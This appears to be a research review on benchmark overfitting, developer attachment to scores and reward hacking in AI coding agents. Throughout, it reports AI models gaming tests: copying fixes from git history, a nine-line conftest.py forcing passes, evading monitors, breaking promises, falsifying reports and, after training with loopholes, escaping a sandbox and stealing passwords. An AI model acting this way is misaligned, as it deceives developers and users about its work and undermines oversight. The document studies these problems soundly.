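At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The explorers had trained on the validation data, either by mixing it into the training set or by switching to it entirely. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries could not match the inflated score at any of these 38 checkpoints, and they also fell short at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short description is therefore a good sign of this kind of overfitting, at least when it is this blatant.

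The same agent, doing the same research job, did almost harmless tuning in one setting and trained on the answers in the other. This supports the view that the two behaviours really differ, because they leave such different traces. But it weakens any version of that view that attributes the difference to whether the researcher is a human or an AI model, because what changed between the settings was what the agent could open and what it was prompted to do.

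### Access or pressure?

The experiment changed access and pressure together, so it cannot separate their effects. Explorers also trained on the validation data in the three tasks where only access and the prompt had changed, so the smaller validation sets and wrong labels were not needed to produce this behavior.

Other experiments suggest that access to shortcuts matters more than pressure. Prasad and colleagues did not tell their agents to win at all costs, but the agents could see the shortcuts and took them in most runs. In a few preliminary runs of a tightly organised research routine, the same team tried pressure without an easy shortcut. They told agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results, or set targets that no agent could reach, and saw no clear cheating.

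Whether the rules forbid a cheat also seems to matter. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asks agents to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark, and some train on the test set. When Prasad and colleagues removed the rules against specific cheats from its prompt, agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules. The samples are very small, and the runs also differed in length.

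In Askarbekuly and colleagues' first study, the error report printed the correct verse numbers after each mistake, and Codex stored them in its programs. In the second, they left these numbers out of the report, set aside 107 of the 258 recordings as a hidden test, told the agents about the test and isolated each run. Codex's programs then contained no stored verse numbers. Leaving aside one recording that it failed to reject as non-recitation, its general method did slightly better than Claude Code's on the hidden recordings. The researchers made all four changes at once, so the study doesn't show which one mattered. Access to the answers alone can't explain the memorising in the first study, though, because Claude Code saw the same answers and stored none.

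None of these experiments reproduces the coding failure exactly. Bertran's explorers trained on leaked answers, which nobody had forbidden. They did not write programs that singled out particular tests, and the experimenters did not train them by reinforcement learning on their scores.

The agents are also a poor stand-in for a research community. Arora and Zhang's expert must know nothing discovered since the test set appeared, but a language model has been trained on a decade of papers about what works on ImageNet. Its 32 tokens can therefore rely on knowledge that other people gained by tuning to the same images. The holdout would not reveal this, because Bertran and colleagues made the validation and holdout sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by splitting the public evaluation images in half. Any inflation from years of tuning to those images would appear equally in both halves. Their results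 are good evidence that one agent's search adds little overfitting, but not that earlier research had added little.

The pressure also comes from different sources. The explorer was under pressure from one sentence in a prompt, which an experimenter could delete, whereas researchers face years of pressure from employers, reviewers and rivals.

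## The view that metric-captured developers produce models that game tests

The rivals and investors who press researchers for higher scores also press the companies that train coding models. On the third view, this pressure ends up shaping the models themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. Some developers treat benchmark scores as the goal.
2. This affects what they build. They train models in RL environments that use the same kind of grader as the benchmarks, choose between versions of a model by score, and don't audit good results.
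3. These choices reinforce test gaming.
4. Developers who cared less about scores would have chosen differently.

Nobody seems to have defended this whole argument, so it is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, argues that academics and companies both have reasons to chase scores and ignore cheating. Gui argues that models learn to look for answers in training environments that leak them, but doesn't attribute the leaks to anyone's attachment to scores. Rogero considers it almost true by definition that training reinforces successful cheating. The comparison with developers who care less about scores has had the least attention, but the argument needs it, because attachment to scores can't explain the models' gaming if every developer would have made the same choices.

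### Competition without capture

Reiter says none of the software developers or companies he has worked with would bypass their own unit tests, because the tests help them sell better software. In AI, he says, academics gain from good benchmark results, and their colleagues place little value on careful experiments. Companies treat benchmarks as marketing, and their valuations rise when they report a good score but don't fall when an academic questions it. He offers this as an observation, without measurements to support it.

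He describes an incentive. A company can chase a score it doesn't believe in because customers compare scores and its rivals publish theirs. A metric-captured developer, by contrast, would mistake the score for the ability. The two behave alike in public, and would differ mainly in whether they keep a better measure in private and trust it when its results differ from the benchmark's.

Alibaba's Qwen Team illustrates how hard it is to tell competition on a metric from capture by it. Its paper *The Verification Horizon* argues that every test or judge is only a proxy for what people want, and also reports that one of the team's models ranked fourth on Code Arena, a public leaderboard. The team also keeps private benchmarks and has trained models on feedback from Alibaba's engineers, drawn from 125,528 records of their work with a coding assistant. That effort would be odd if the leaderboard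 were the goal, so this looks more like competition than capture, though one team's published account isn't enough to show what drives the industry.

### How choosing by score favours a cheat

A developer can select a cheating model without wanting one. Let s be the share of problems that a model solves honestly, and h the share of the remaining problems that it passes by cheating. Then

Score = s + (1 − s)h

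Suppose version A solves 70% of the problems and never cheats, so it scores 0.70. Version B solves 66% and passes a quarter of the rest by cheating, so it scores 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.745. A developer who looks only at the scores will keep B, even though it solves fewer problems. B would still score higher if it cheated on only an eighth of the problems it couldn't solve.

An audit that catches a share c of the cheats lowers B's score to 0.66 + 0.085(1 − c), which is below 0.70 when c is more than about 53%. Real audits may not catch that many. In ImpossibleBench, the language models that looked for cheats caught between 42% and 65% of them on SWE-bench tasks, so the weakest would have left B with the higher score.

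Cheating raises scores most on hard benchmarks. If h is 0.25, it adds 20 points for a model that can solve a fifth of the problems and just over one point for a model that can solve 95%. A company that wants to impress people with its score on a new, difficult benchmark therefore has the most to gain if its model cheats unnoticed.

The formula assumes that B cheats only where it would otherwise have failed, but a model may also stop doing work that it could have done. *The Verification Horizon* reports what looks like a case of this. The Qwen Team trained a model, Qwen-Turbo, by reinforcement learning on software bugs, with and without a monitor. The monitor read the commands, network requests and edits in each attempt and penalised signs that the model had looked up the answer. At intervals, another model searched recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added these to the monitor's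 list.

The table counts a pass as clean if the monitor did not flag it. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 65.7 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 67.2 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 50.3 |
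| Average | 68.8 | 61.1 | 40.2 | 60.5 |

Anyone choosing by the ordinary pass rate would keep the unmonitored model on all three benchmarks, even though its rate of clean passes was 20 points lower on average. An audit would need to catch only about 28% of the cheats to put the monitored model ahead on average.

The 20-point figure may be too high. The clean rate counts every flagged pass as a failure, even if the model could have solved the problem honestly. The monitored model also learned to avoid this monitor, so any trick the monitor misses would count as clean. But neither doubt affects the first two columns, which show what a developer without a monitor would see.

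This mechanism doesn't depend on the developer's motives. A company that cares only about real ability, but uses an unaudited benchmark to estimate it, will also pick version B. How often companies choose this way is uncertain, because they rarely publish the versions they reject. Meta's 27 private entries on Chatbot Arena suggest that some do, at least for chat models.

### Leaks and weak tests

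Many of the flaws in coding environments look like mistakes. Gui explains how a common one arises. To build a task from a real bug, engineers copy a public project and reset it to a date before the bug was fixed. A Git reset moves the markers that point to the current version, but the fix stays on the disk until someone runs a clean-up command. A model that knows Git well can find it there. An engineer who has never tried to cheat might easily overlook this.

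Environments can also accept wrong code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models try to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug. He ran the passing patches and the original programmers' fix to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8% on average, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. One patch checked whether particular test functions had called it and behaved differently if they had.

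Those models had been instructed to cheat. To find out what tests reward in ordinary use, Rajan examined the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had trained it on other agents' attempts to fix bugs, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 of these attempts, and 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed the attempts that differed and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Further reviews put that figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. The figure was 5.4% in a second public training set, but no person checked the labels for either set.

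So this model learned something wrong from roughly one in fifteen of the examples chosen to train it. A few were cheats, such as a program that recognised the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. Others were merely incomplete, such as one that loaded 400 of the 589 components it should have. It isn't clear how much harm this does. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed the score on unseen problems by only 0.20 points.

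The benchmarks themselves are easier to break. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a coding agent that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only a nine-line file called conftest.py, which the test program loads automatically and which changed every result to a pass. The scoring system restores the original test files, which is why the edits that CAISI caught made no difference, but it leaves new files in place.

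This shows how much a model could cheat, but not how often models do. It also provides little evidence about metric capture. Wang and colleagues attribute the flaws to the lack of an "adversarial mindset", and a benchmark's designer gains nothing from a flaw that lets every model score 100%.

*TestJack* audited 4,487 passes by leading models on five benchmarks, three of which had been designed to avoid weak tests. For each pass, it wrote new tests based on the task description and kept only those that the reference solution passed. In 34.4% of cases the model's code violated a requirement of the task, and counting those as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Many of these failures may be ordinary mistakes rather than gaming. But a developer who publishes the higher figure without checking it still gives buyers the wrong idea of what the model can do.

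Expense is a weak excuse for not looking for problems, though it may be why developers don't check. Rajan's checks of the SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36 in model fees, and those of the first training set cost $45.88. A cheaper version of TestJack found 72.4% of the violations for 15.4% of the cost on the three benchmarks where it was tested. An audit that caught 72.4% of cheats would reverse the choice between versions A and B.

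Faulty tests are hard to repair. When Rajan had a language model write better tests, 61.9% of them rejected the correct solution. A judging model marked seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes for every task in the benchmark. At that rate, a training set of 100,000 tasks would take one person about 27 years. This workload is a fair reason to train on some faulty tests, but not a good one for announcing a record score without reading a sample of the passing solutions.

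### IQuest-Coder's 81.4%

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by searching the project's history and copying the fix. The developers then reran the test and lowered the score to 76.2%. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a technology blog, attributes the error to outdated copies of the test environment that still contained the project's later history.

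A quarter of 81.4% is about 20 points, but the correction lowered the score by only 5.2. If nothing else changed between the two tests, the model could solve about three-quarters of the copied problems by itself. In the formula, s is 0.762 and h is about 0.22, which is close to the invented figure for version B.

One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, preferred to assume a "genuine oversight" rather than "benchmaxxing", slang for tuning a model to benchmarks. The laboratory had published the full records of the model's attempts, which a team that knew about the copying would be unlikely to do.

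But a team's hopes can affect which mistakes it catches. Engineers who expect 75% will look for a bug if they get 50%, but they have less reason to look if they get 81.4%. Mistakes that raise a score are therefore more likely to survive until publication than mistakes that lower it, and some may never be found. Published scores would then be too high on average even if every mistake were honest. This is the most plausible way for attachment to scores to do damage, and it doesn't require anyone to tolerate cheating. We can only guess whether it happened at IQuest, because nobody outside the team knows what it checked before the announcement.

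### What training does with a leak

Of the four premises, the claim that training on leaky environments reinforces cheating has the best evidence. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen Team tried to prevent such cheating. The team first removed the usual leaks, including the links from each project to its online copy. Later in training, the agent began to restore those links or to download the project again with other commands.

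Cutting off the internet would have stopped this, but agents need it to install software and read documentation. Cao and colleagues instead blocked any command that contained both a code repository's address and a word associated with downloading, such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why. They then read a number of attempts and found that the cheating had effectively disappeared. They also plotted a training run without the blocker, in which the agent learned to fetch the answers as it grew more capable. Rogero reprints the two curves as evidence that training reinforces cheating.

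In *The Verification Horizon*, published a few months later, the same team says that cleaning up the environment is not enough because better models find shortcuts that engineers did not foresee. The team therefore introduced a monitor that checks for a growing list of tricks.

Gui's evidence for the same premise is indirect, because he did not observe the training of the models he tested. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, partly fills this gap. Xiaomi's developers trained a Qwen model in environments that still contained the repository's later history and counted commands such as "git log --all" as training went on. They concluded that the model tended to earn reward by looking at future fixes. The count is a rough measure of this behavior, since Gui regards that command as ordinary engineering practice.

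A leak does not always reward cheating, though. *SWE-Master* (2026) compared a coding agent's results with Git commands blocked and allowed. Allowing them lowered its success rate from 61.4% to 58.4%, apparently because the agent wasn't skilled enough to cheat well and wasted effort trying. After the Qwen Team closed the obvious leaks, attempts that tampered with the grading program passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, while those that retrieved an existing solution passed 72%. Models cheat more on hard problems, so these figures partly reflect difficulty. Still, they suggest that a developer can remove most of the reward for one kind of cheating while another kind is still rewarded.

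The Qwen Team explains why developers train on graders that models can game by pointing to the weaknesses of each kind of grader, rather than to leaderboards. A good grader must be practical to run at scale, faithful to what people want, and robust when a model tries to exploit it. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust but check only a small part of what people want. Language-model judges also scale well and are more faithful, but a model can learn to fool them. For instance, judges that read the code of web pages gave higher scores to longer code, and models in training padded their code. Human experts are faithful and robust but far too slow.

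If this is right, even a developer who never looked at a leaderboard would reward some gaming, as the makers of the boat race and the grasping robot did. It would also explain why RL environments resemble benchmarks. Both need a grader that is cheap to run on many programs and fairly hard to fool. Unit tests meet both needs, whereas language-model judges are easier to fool and human experts are too slow.

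A developer who cannot build a perfect grader may still be responsible for leaving a known loophole open. *The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of training on an imperfect objective, yet its monitor reduced the share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut from 28.57% to 0.56%.

### Would other developers have chosen differently?

Several teams in a highly competitive field did close their leaks. The *Maco-RL* team removed old build files and spare copies of the source code after its models copied answers from them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes hiding the project history from the agent and letting it connect only to approved internet services. The MiMo-V2-Flash and SWE-Master teams took similar steps. These teams looked for leaks and published what they found, so they may be more careful than most.

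Developers' choices don't reveal what they value either, because closing leaks also helps a company that cares only about its ranking. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8's scores fell sharply when the coding company Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. A company that expects such checks will want a model that can solve the tasks without access to the answers, such as the monitored model in the Qwen Team's experiment.

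A developer who cares only about the headline score will choose differently from one who cares about the model when a repair improves the model but not the score. The Qwen Team also filtered its training tasks, using a language model to discard those with unclear instructions or tests that did not match them. The filter improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, then the best-known of the three. A developer watching only SWE-bench Verified would have had no reason to use the filter, as the argument predicts. Because the Qwen Team did use it, the example shows an incentive to skip such repairs but not a developer acting on that incentive.

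In another case, Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months before a crash in July 2026 revealed it. OpenAI withdrew the models' access, fixed the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the system. OpenAI may have continued because it was too attached to the model's results, afraid of losing time to a rival, or confident in the repair.

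Those possibilities correspond to a disposition, an incentive and an oversight. They can produce the same unaudited score, but the remedies differ.

| Explanation | Why the developer doesn't audit a good score | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | It takes the score for the ability, so it sees nothing to check | People inside the company who judge models by other measures |
| Incentive | It suspects that the score is too high but gains by publishing it | Buyers or outside auditors who make an inflated score costly |
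| Oversight | It doesn't know about the flaw | Someone pointing it out |

Metric capture is a disposition to care about scores, which is different from an oversight or a response to incentives. IQuest's quick correction fits an oversight, but a company responding to incentives would also have corrected the score once outsiders had found the copying. A better test is whether a developer closes a leak that nobody else knows about when doing so will lower its published score. The teams that cleaned up their training environments come closest to passing, although they gained some credit by writing about it. Testing the argument properly would require comparing developers that have similar budgets and rivals but differ in how much they care about scores, and nobody has done this.

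## Whether researchers or models come to value the score itself

A company that publishes an inflated score to win customers still wants the customers. It is captured only if the score has replaced what it used to want. Researchers who tune to a test set and models that special-case their unit tests could also chase a score without valuing it for its own sake, so the same question arises of whether they are captured.

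### What capture takes away

Nguyen sets three conditions for value capture:

1. A person or group has rich or subtle values, or is still forming them.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually simplified and often a number.
3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

He gave much the same definition in a podcast interview just after his book *The Score* (2026) came out, according to Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

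People can be captured by a metric even if they consent to it. Someone who buys a step counter hoping that it will determine how they exercise is captured if it does. People can also be captured without changing how they describe their values. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic still claims to care about truth but judges each article by its citations and the rank of the journal. Similarly, a machine learning researcher could sincerely want machines that understand language but judge each week's work by a benchmark.

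People can respond to a metric's incentives without being captured by it. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. Administrators could pursue a higher rank without changing their own values. Nguyen thinks the applicants are the clearer case of capture, since most of them seemed to take "best" to mean "highest ranked". He also cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which its creators published with prominent warnings that it was an oversimplification. Governments still worked to improve their position, although no concrete reward depended on it.

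Nguyen objects that captured values fit the person badly. People normally adjust their values by living with them and noticing what bores or absorbs them, but someone who accepts a scale as given never does this. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then tried to climb as elegantly as he could, and enjoyed it.

Metrics fit individuals badly because large organisations need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. The English once measured land in hides, each the area needed to support an average family. The size of a hide varied with the soil and the weather, so only locals could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, but it's a poor guide to how many people the land can feed. Similarly, accuracy on a fixed test set lets distant laboratories compare their models, but an individual researcher can't use it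 to judge which problem is worth working on for the next three years.

Benchmarks differ from step counters in that machine learning researchers built many of them for their own use. Nguyen uses a separate term, "value swamping", for values that people help to set but have to simplify so that a large group can act on them. In his slightly fictionalised example, humanities professors who cared about creativity campaigned for more posts and more diverse staff, because they could count those. Some of what looks like capture among researchers may be swamping, since they helped to choose the number, though they lose the same nuance.

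### Three researchers with the same score

Suppose three researchers each spend a year raising accuracy on an image benchmark by two points.

The careerist researcher knows that part of her gain on the benchmark is luck. She tunes to the test set because reviewers like record scores, and she would abandon the benchmark as soon as they did. She doesn't value the score itself, though she may have come to value publications for their own sake.

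The forgetful researcher is an example of application capture. He started out wanting machines that could see, and he still gives that as his aim, but he now uses only the score to decide whether an idea has worked. If a colleague showed him that his two-point gain disappeared on new images, he would still count the year as a success.

The careful researcher trusts the benchmark because models that do well on it tend to do well on other datasets, and she would stop using it if that changed. On Nguyen's account she isn't captured, however many hours she spends on the score, because she has a goal beyond it. But Recht and colleagues checked ImageNet only after a decade of heavy use, so anyone who trusted it before then was right partly by luck. She could also become captured later, since Nguyen observes that many captures begin as a harmless use of a proxy and that people forget the larger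 goal over the years.

The three could publish identical papers. Their differences would show only when raising the score no longer served the goal and they had to choose. The careerist would then do what reviewers reward, the forgetful researcher would pursue the score, and the careful researcher would pursue the goal. Nobody seems to have tested this on real researchers, so the evidence about their attitudes comes mostly from asking them.

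For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, all graduate students or postdocs, about language model leaderboards. They report that all eight distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model, and seven knew that companies could tune their models to fixed benchmarks.

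The paradox may be weaker than it sounds. Only six of the eight interviewees showed this mixture of distrust and use, according to the count of interview themes, and five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand.

Pressure to compete depended on the field. All three researchers who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models. Those who studied human-computer interaction, or systems and privacy, reported no such pressure. This sounds more like the careerist's situation than the forgetful researcher's, because the demand came from reviewers and the researchers could describe it as such. One researcher avoided crowded benchmarks and looked for areas the leaderboards didn't cover.

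Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that eight interviews can establish very little. They mostly asked about choosing a model to use, but the people under pressure to tune are those who build models. Interviews are also a poor way to detect application capture, because a captured researcher would describe the same values as before and so could talk like the careful researcher while working like the forgetful one.

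### Making a model choose

Models pose the same problem, but an experimenter can make a model choose between what it believes the grader rewards and what users or developers want. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it chooses the former. Test gaming alone doesn't prove that a model is reward-seeking, because the model might have picked up a habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" without knowing that a grader exists.

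Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for something broader than habit. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They then did the following with each version:

1. They wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and manuals about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and another authority prefers the opposite.
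2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the styles they used.

The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The team had tried describing one authority at a time, but models guessed that the others would agree with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law preferred a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

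Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. When the team told GPT-5.5 what the grader and the users preferred, it treated the difference as a test and wrote the code in the users' style.

If p is the share of programs in a given style, the team's measure is

gap = logit(p when the grader prefers the style) − logit(p when the grader prefers the opposite)

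where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This scale gives proper weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a share has little room to move. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late versions of o3 whenever the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against EU law. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of longer tasks in which the model worked as an agent.

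Preferring one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
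|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, while believing that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty had almost no effect. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

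The same method links reward-seeking to test tampering. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit-test files. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to tamper had apparently made the models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general, which a narrow habit of editing tests would not do.

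Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and training a model on fake documents could change it in unintended ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments before their own method worked reliably. It is still a reason not to assume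 that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

A deeper limit is that the experiment can't tell the careerist from the forgetful researcher. A model would side with the grader whether it pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking, so "values the score" may be too specific, even for a model that reliably chases it.

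### Why training might produce reward-seekers

The effect of training on a trait can be worked out without knowing whether the model "wants" anything. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution. For a trait that each attempt either has or lacks, the part of the equation that describes selection comes to

push ∝ p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

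Here p is the share of attempts with the trait, r₁ is their average reward and r₀ is the average reward of the rest. The formula applies whether or not the trait causes the reward. If attempts that mention the grader score higher because the model happens to think harder in them, mentions of the grader will become more common too.

In a test on school mathematics problems, the equation accurately described how a model's internal features changed during training. Whether a feature initially accompanied correct answers was associated with the direction in which it later moved, but not with how far or how steadily it moved.

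Teun van der Weij and colleagues take a similar approach in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026). Their framework measures the training pressures that make some traits more common, so researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

One such argument concerns variety. *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

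An invented example shows why this might be true. Suppose each environment has its own loophole, which adds 0.5 to the reward when the model exploits it. Studying the grader to work out what it checks adds only 0.2, but does so in every environment. Over 1,000 training attempts in a single environment, the loophole earns up to 500 extra points and studying the grader earns up to 200, so training favours the loophole. If those attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, each loophole gets only 100 attempts and earns at most 50 points, while studying the grader still earns up to 200.

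A model may rarely think about its grader at first, which would slow this down. But in the toy mathematical model that *Physics of RL* uses, given enough variety, reward-seeking thoughts dominate after training, however unlikely they were at first.

But finding out what the user wants, and doing it, also works in every environment with a sound grader, so variety should favour that strategy over narrow tricks too. Variety favours reward-seeking over honest work only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, as when a unit test checks for the wrong answer. A developer could therefore keep the variety and repair the graders, although the repairs are slow and expensive.

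### When cheating spreads

A researcher who tunes to a test set doesn't usually go on to forge data or steal from the department. In models, cheating may spread more easily to other behaviour. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model learns to cheat in real training environments. Højmark and colleagues, summarising this and related work, write that training on open cheating increased misbehaviour on quite different tasks because the models came to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

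MacDiarmid and colleagues tried telling the model during training that cheating is allowed, which is called inoculation prompting, and this partly prevented the spread. That makes sense if the harm comes from the conflict between the grader and the developer rather than from cheating itself. A model that cheats with permission is doing what the developer said, so it isn't practising putting the grader above the developer. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculated models still behaved badly in some circumstances.

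Something similar might explain why test tuning seems to do so little harm to researchers' characters. Much of it happens in sample code that everyone can read, so researchers don't have to practise deceiving anyone. This is a guess that no one has tested.

In 2026 researchers took the experiment much further, training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments they knew had loopholes. Before training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated security tests. Afterwards it escaped from its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. Yet it seemed to behave well wherever there was no clear grader and misbehaviour earned nothing. The researchers also found no sign that it was protecting itself or planning for reward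 beyond the current task.

This model comes closer than any other to matching Nguyen's description. He requires a metric to dominate only some part of life, and the score seems to have determined how this model behaved whenever it was being scored. Because the model had no further aim, it looks more like the forgetful researcher than the careerist.

The evidence is limited because the researchers left in loopholes that a developer would normally work to close. The result therefore applies to training with weak safeguards, not to the models that companies ordinarily release. The attacks also took place in simulations. Good behaviour in tests without an obvious grader is weak evidence too, because the model may suspect a grader anywhere.

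### Did the model have anything to lose?

Capture replaces one set of values with another, or interrupts their formation. A critic can object that a model has no values before reinforcement learning on test scores gives it its first goals. On this view, "captured" is the wrong word because the model never had a different goal.

The objection overlooks how developers train language models. Before heavy reinforcement learning, a model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and usually from examples chosen to show how an assistant should behave. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* treats the result as a starting point with its own good or bad tendencies, and argues that these affect what the model learns next. Strategies a model happens to try early get reinforced and crowd out others. The Opus-sized model started with such tendencies, including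 one against attacking strangers' computers.

Models can also keep talking as their earlier training taught them to after their behaviour has changed. METR found that models that had cheated disowned the cheating when asked about it. Application capture looks much the same from outside, because the stated value stays intact while behaviour follows the score. But a model could also have learned to give the approved answer about cheating in conversation and to cheat when coding, without holding either as a value.

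Nguyen's definition is broader than the objection assumes, because it includes people who are still working out what they value and adopt a ready-made metric as a shortcut. A student who picks the top-ranked law school without ever asking what she wanted from law is captured, even though she had no settled view to give up. A half-trained model could also count as captured.

His account of the harm is harder to apply to models. The student loses the chance to find out, through boredom and enjoyment, what kind of legal career would suit her. Nobody knows whether a model has experiences from which it could learn that a goal suits it badly, or whether its life could go better under a different one. If not, the score can still come to determine a model's decisions, but the people harmed are the users who wanted working code.

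## Whether some developers' models cheat more, and why

If attachment to scores leads developers to build models that cheat, some companies' models should cheat more than others', and the companies' habits should predict which. In 2026 several groups tested models from different companies on the same tasks and measured how often the models cheated. They didn't measure how the companies behave, so their results can show whether some companies' models cheat more, but not whether the companies' attitudes toward scores are the reason.

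### Company or training method?

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models jobs such as tracing a fault through server logs or speeding up a slow program. Every job has an honest solution, and the instructions don't mention cheating. The models can open some of the files the grader relies on, as they can in many public benchmarks. Thaman recorded every command and used fixed rules to identify cheating.

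One task was to find certain requests in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found an index in the folder that already listed the answers and copied them in two commands. Another task was to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, which never opens the model file, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

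Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, while R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. The average rate was 1.1% for Anthropic's four models, 2.7% for Google's two, 7.0% for OpenAI's five and 7.3% for DeepSeek's two. But models from the same company differed widely. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and early training as R1-Zero, cheated 0.6% of the time, and OpenAI's models ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3.

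Which company made a model accounts for about 37% of the variation among the 13 models' cheating rates. That is not much more than the 25% that sorting the models at random into four groups of the same sizes would account for on average. Thaman also distinguishes five models whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning (R1-Zero and four of OpenAI's). Separating those five from the other eight accounts for 77% of the variation, compared with about 8% for a random split.

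The 77% may be too high. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much reinforcement learning each model had, so the classification is partly a judgement, and Thaman may have made it after seeing the rates. The comparison of the two DeepSeek models doesn't depend on that judgement, but their later training differed in other ways.

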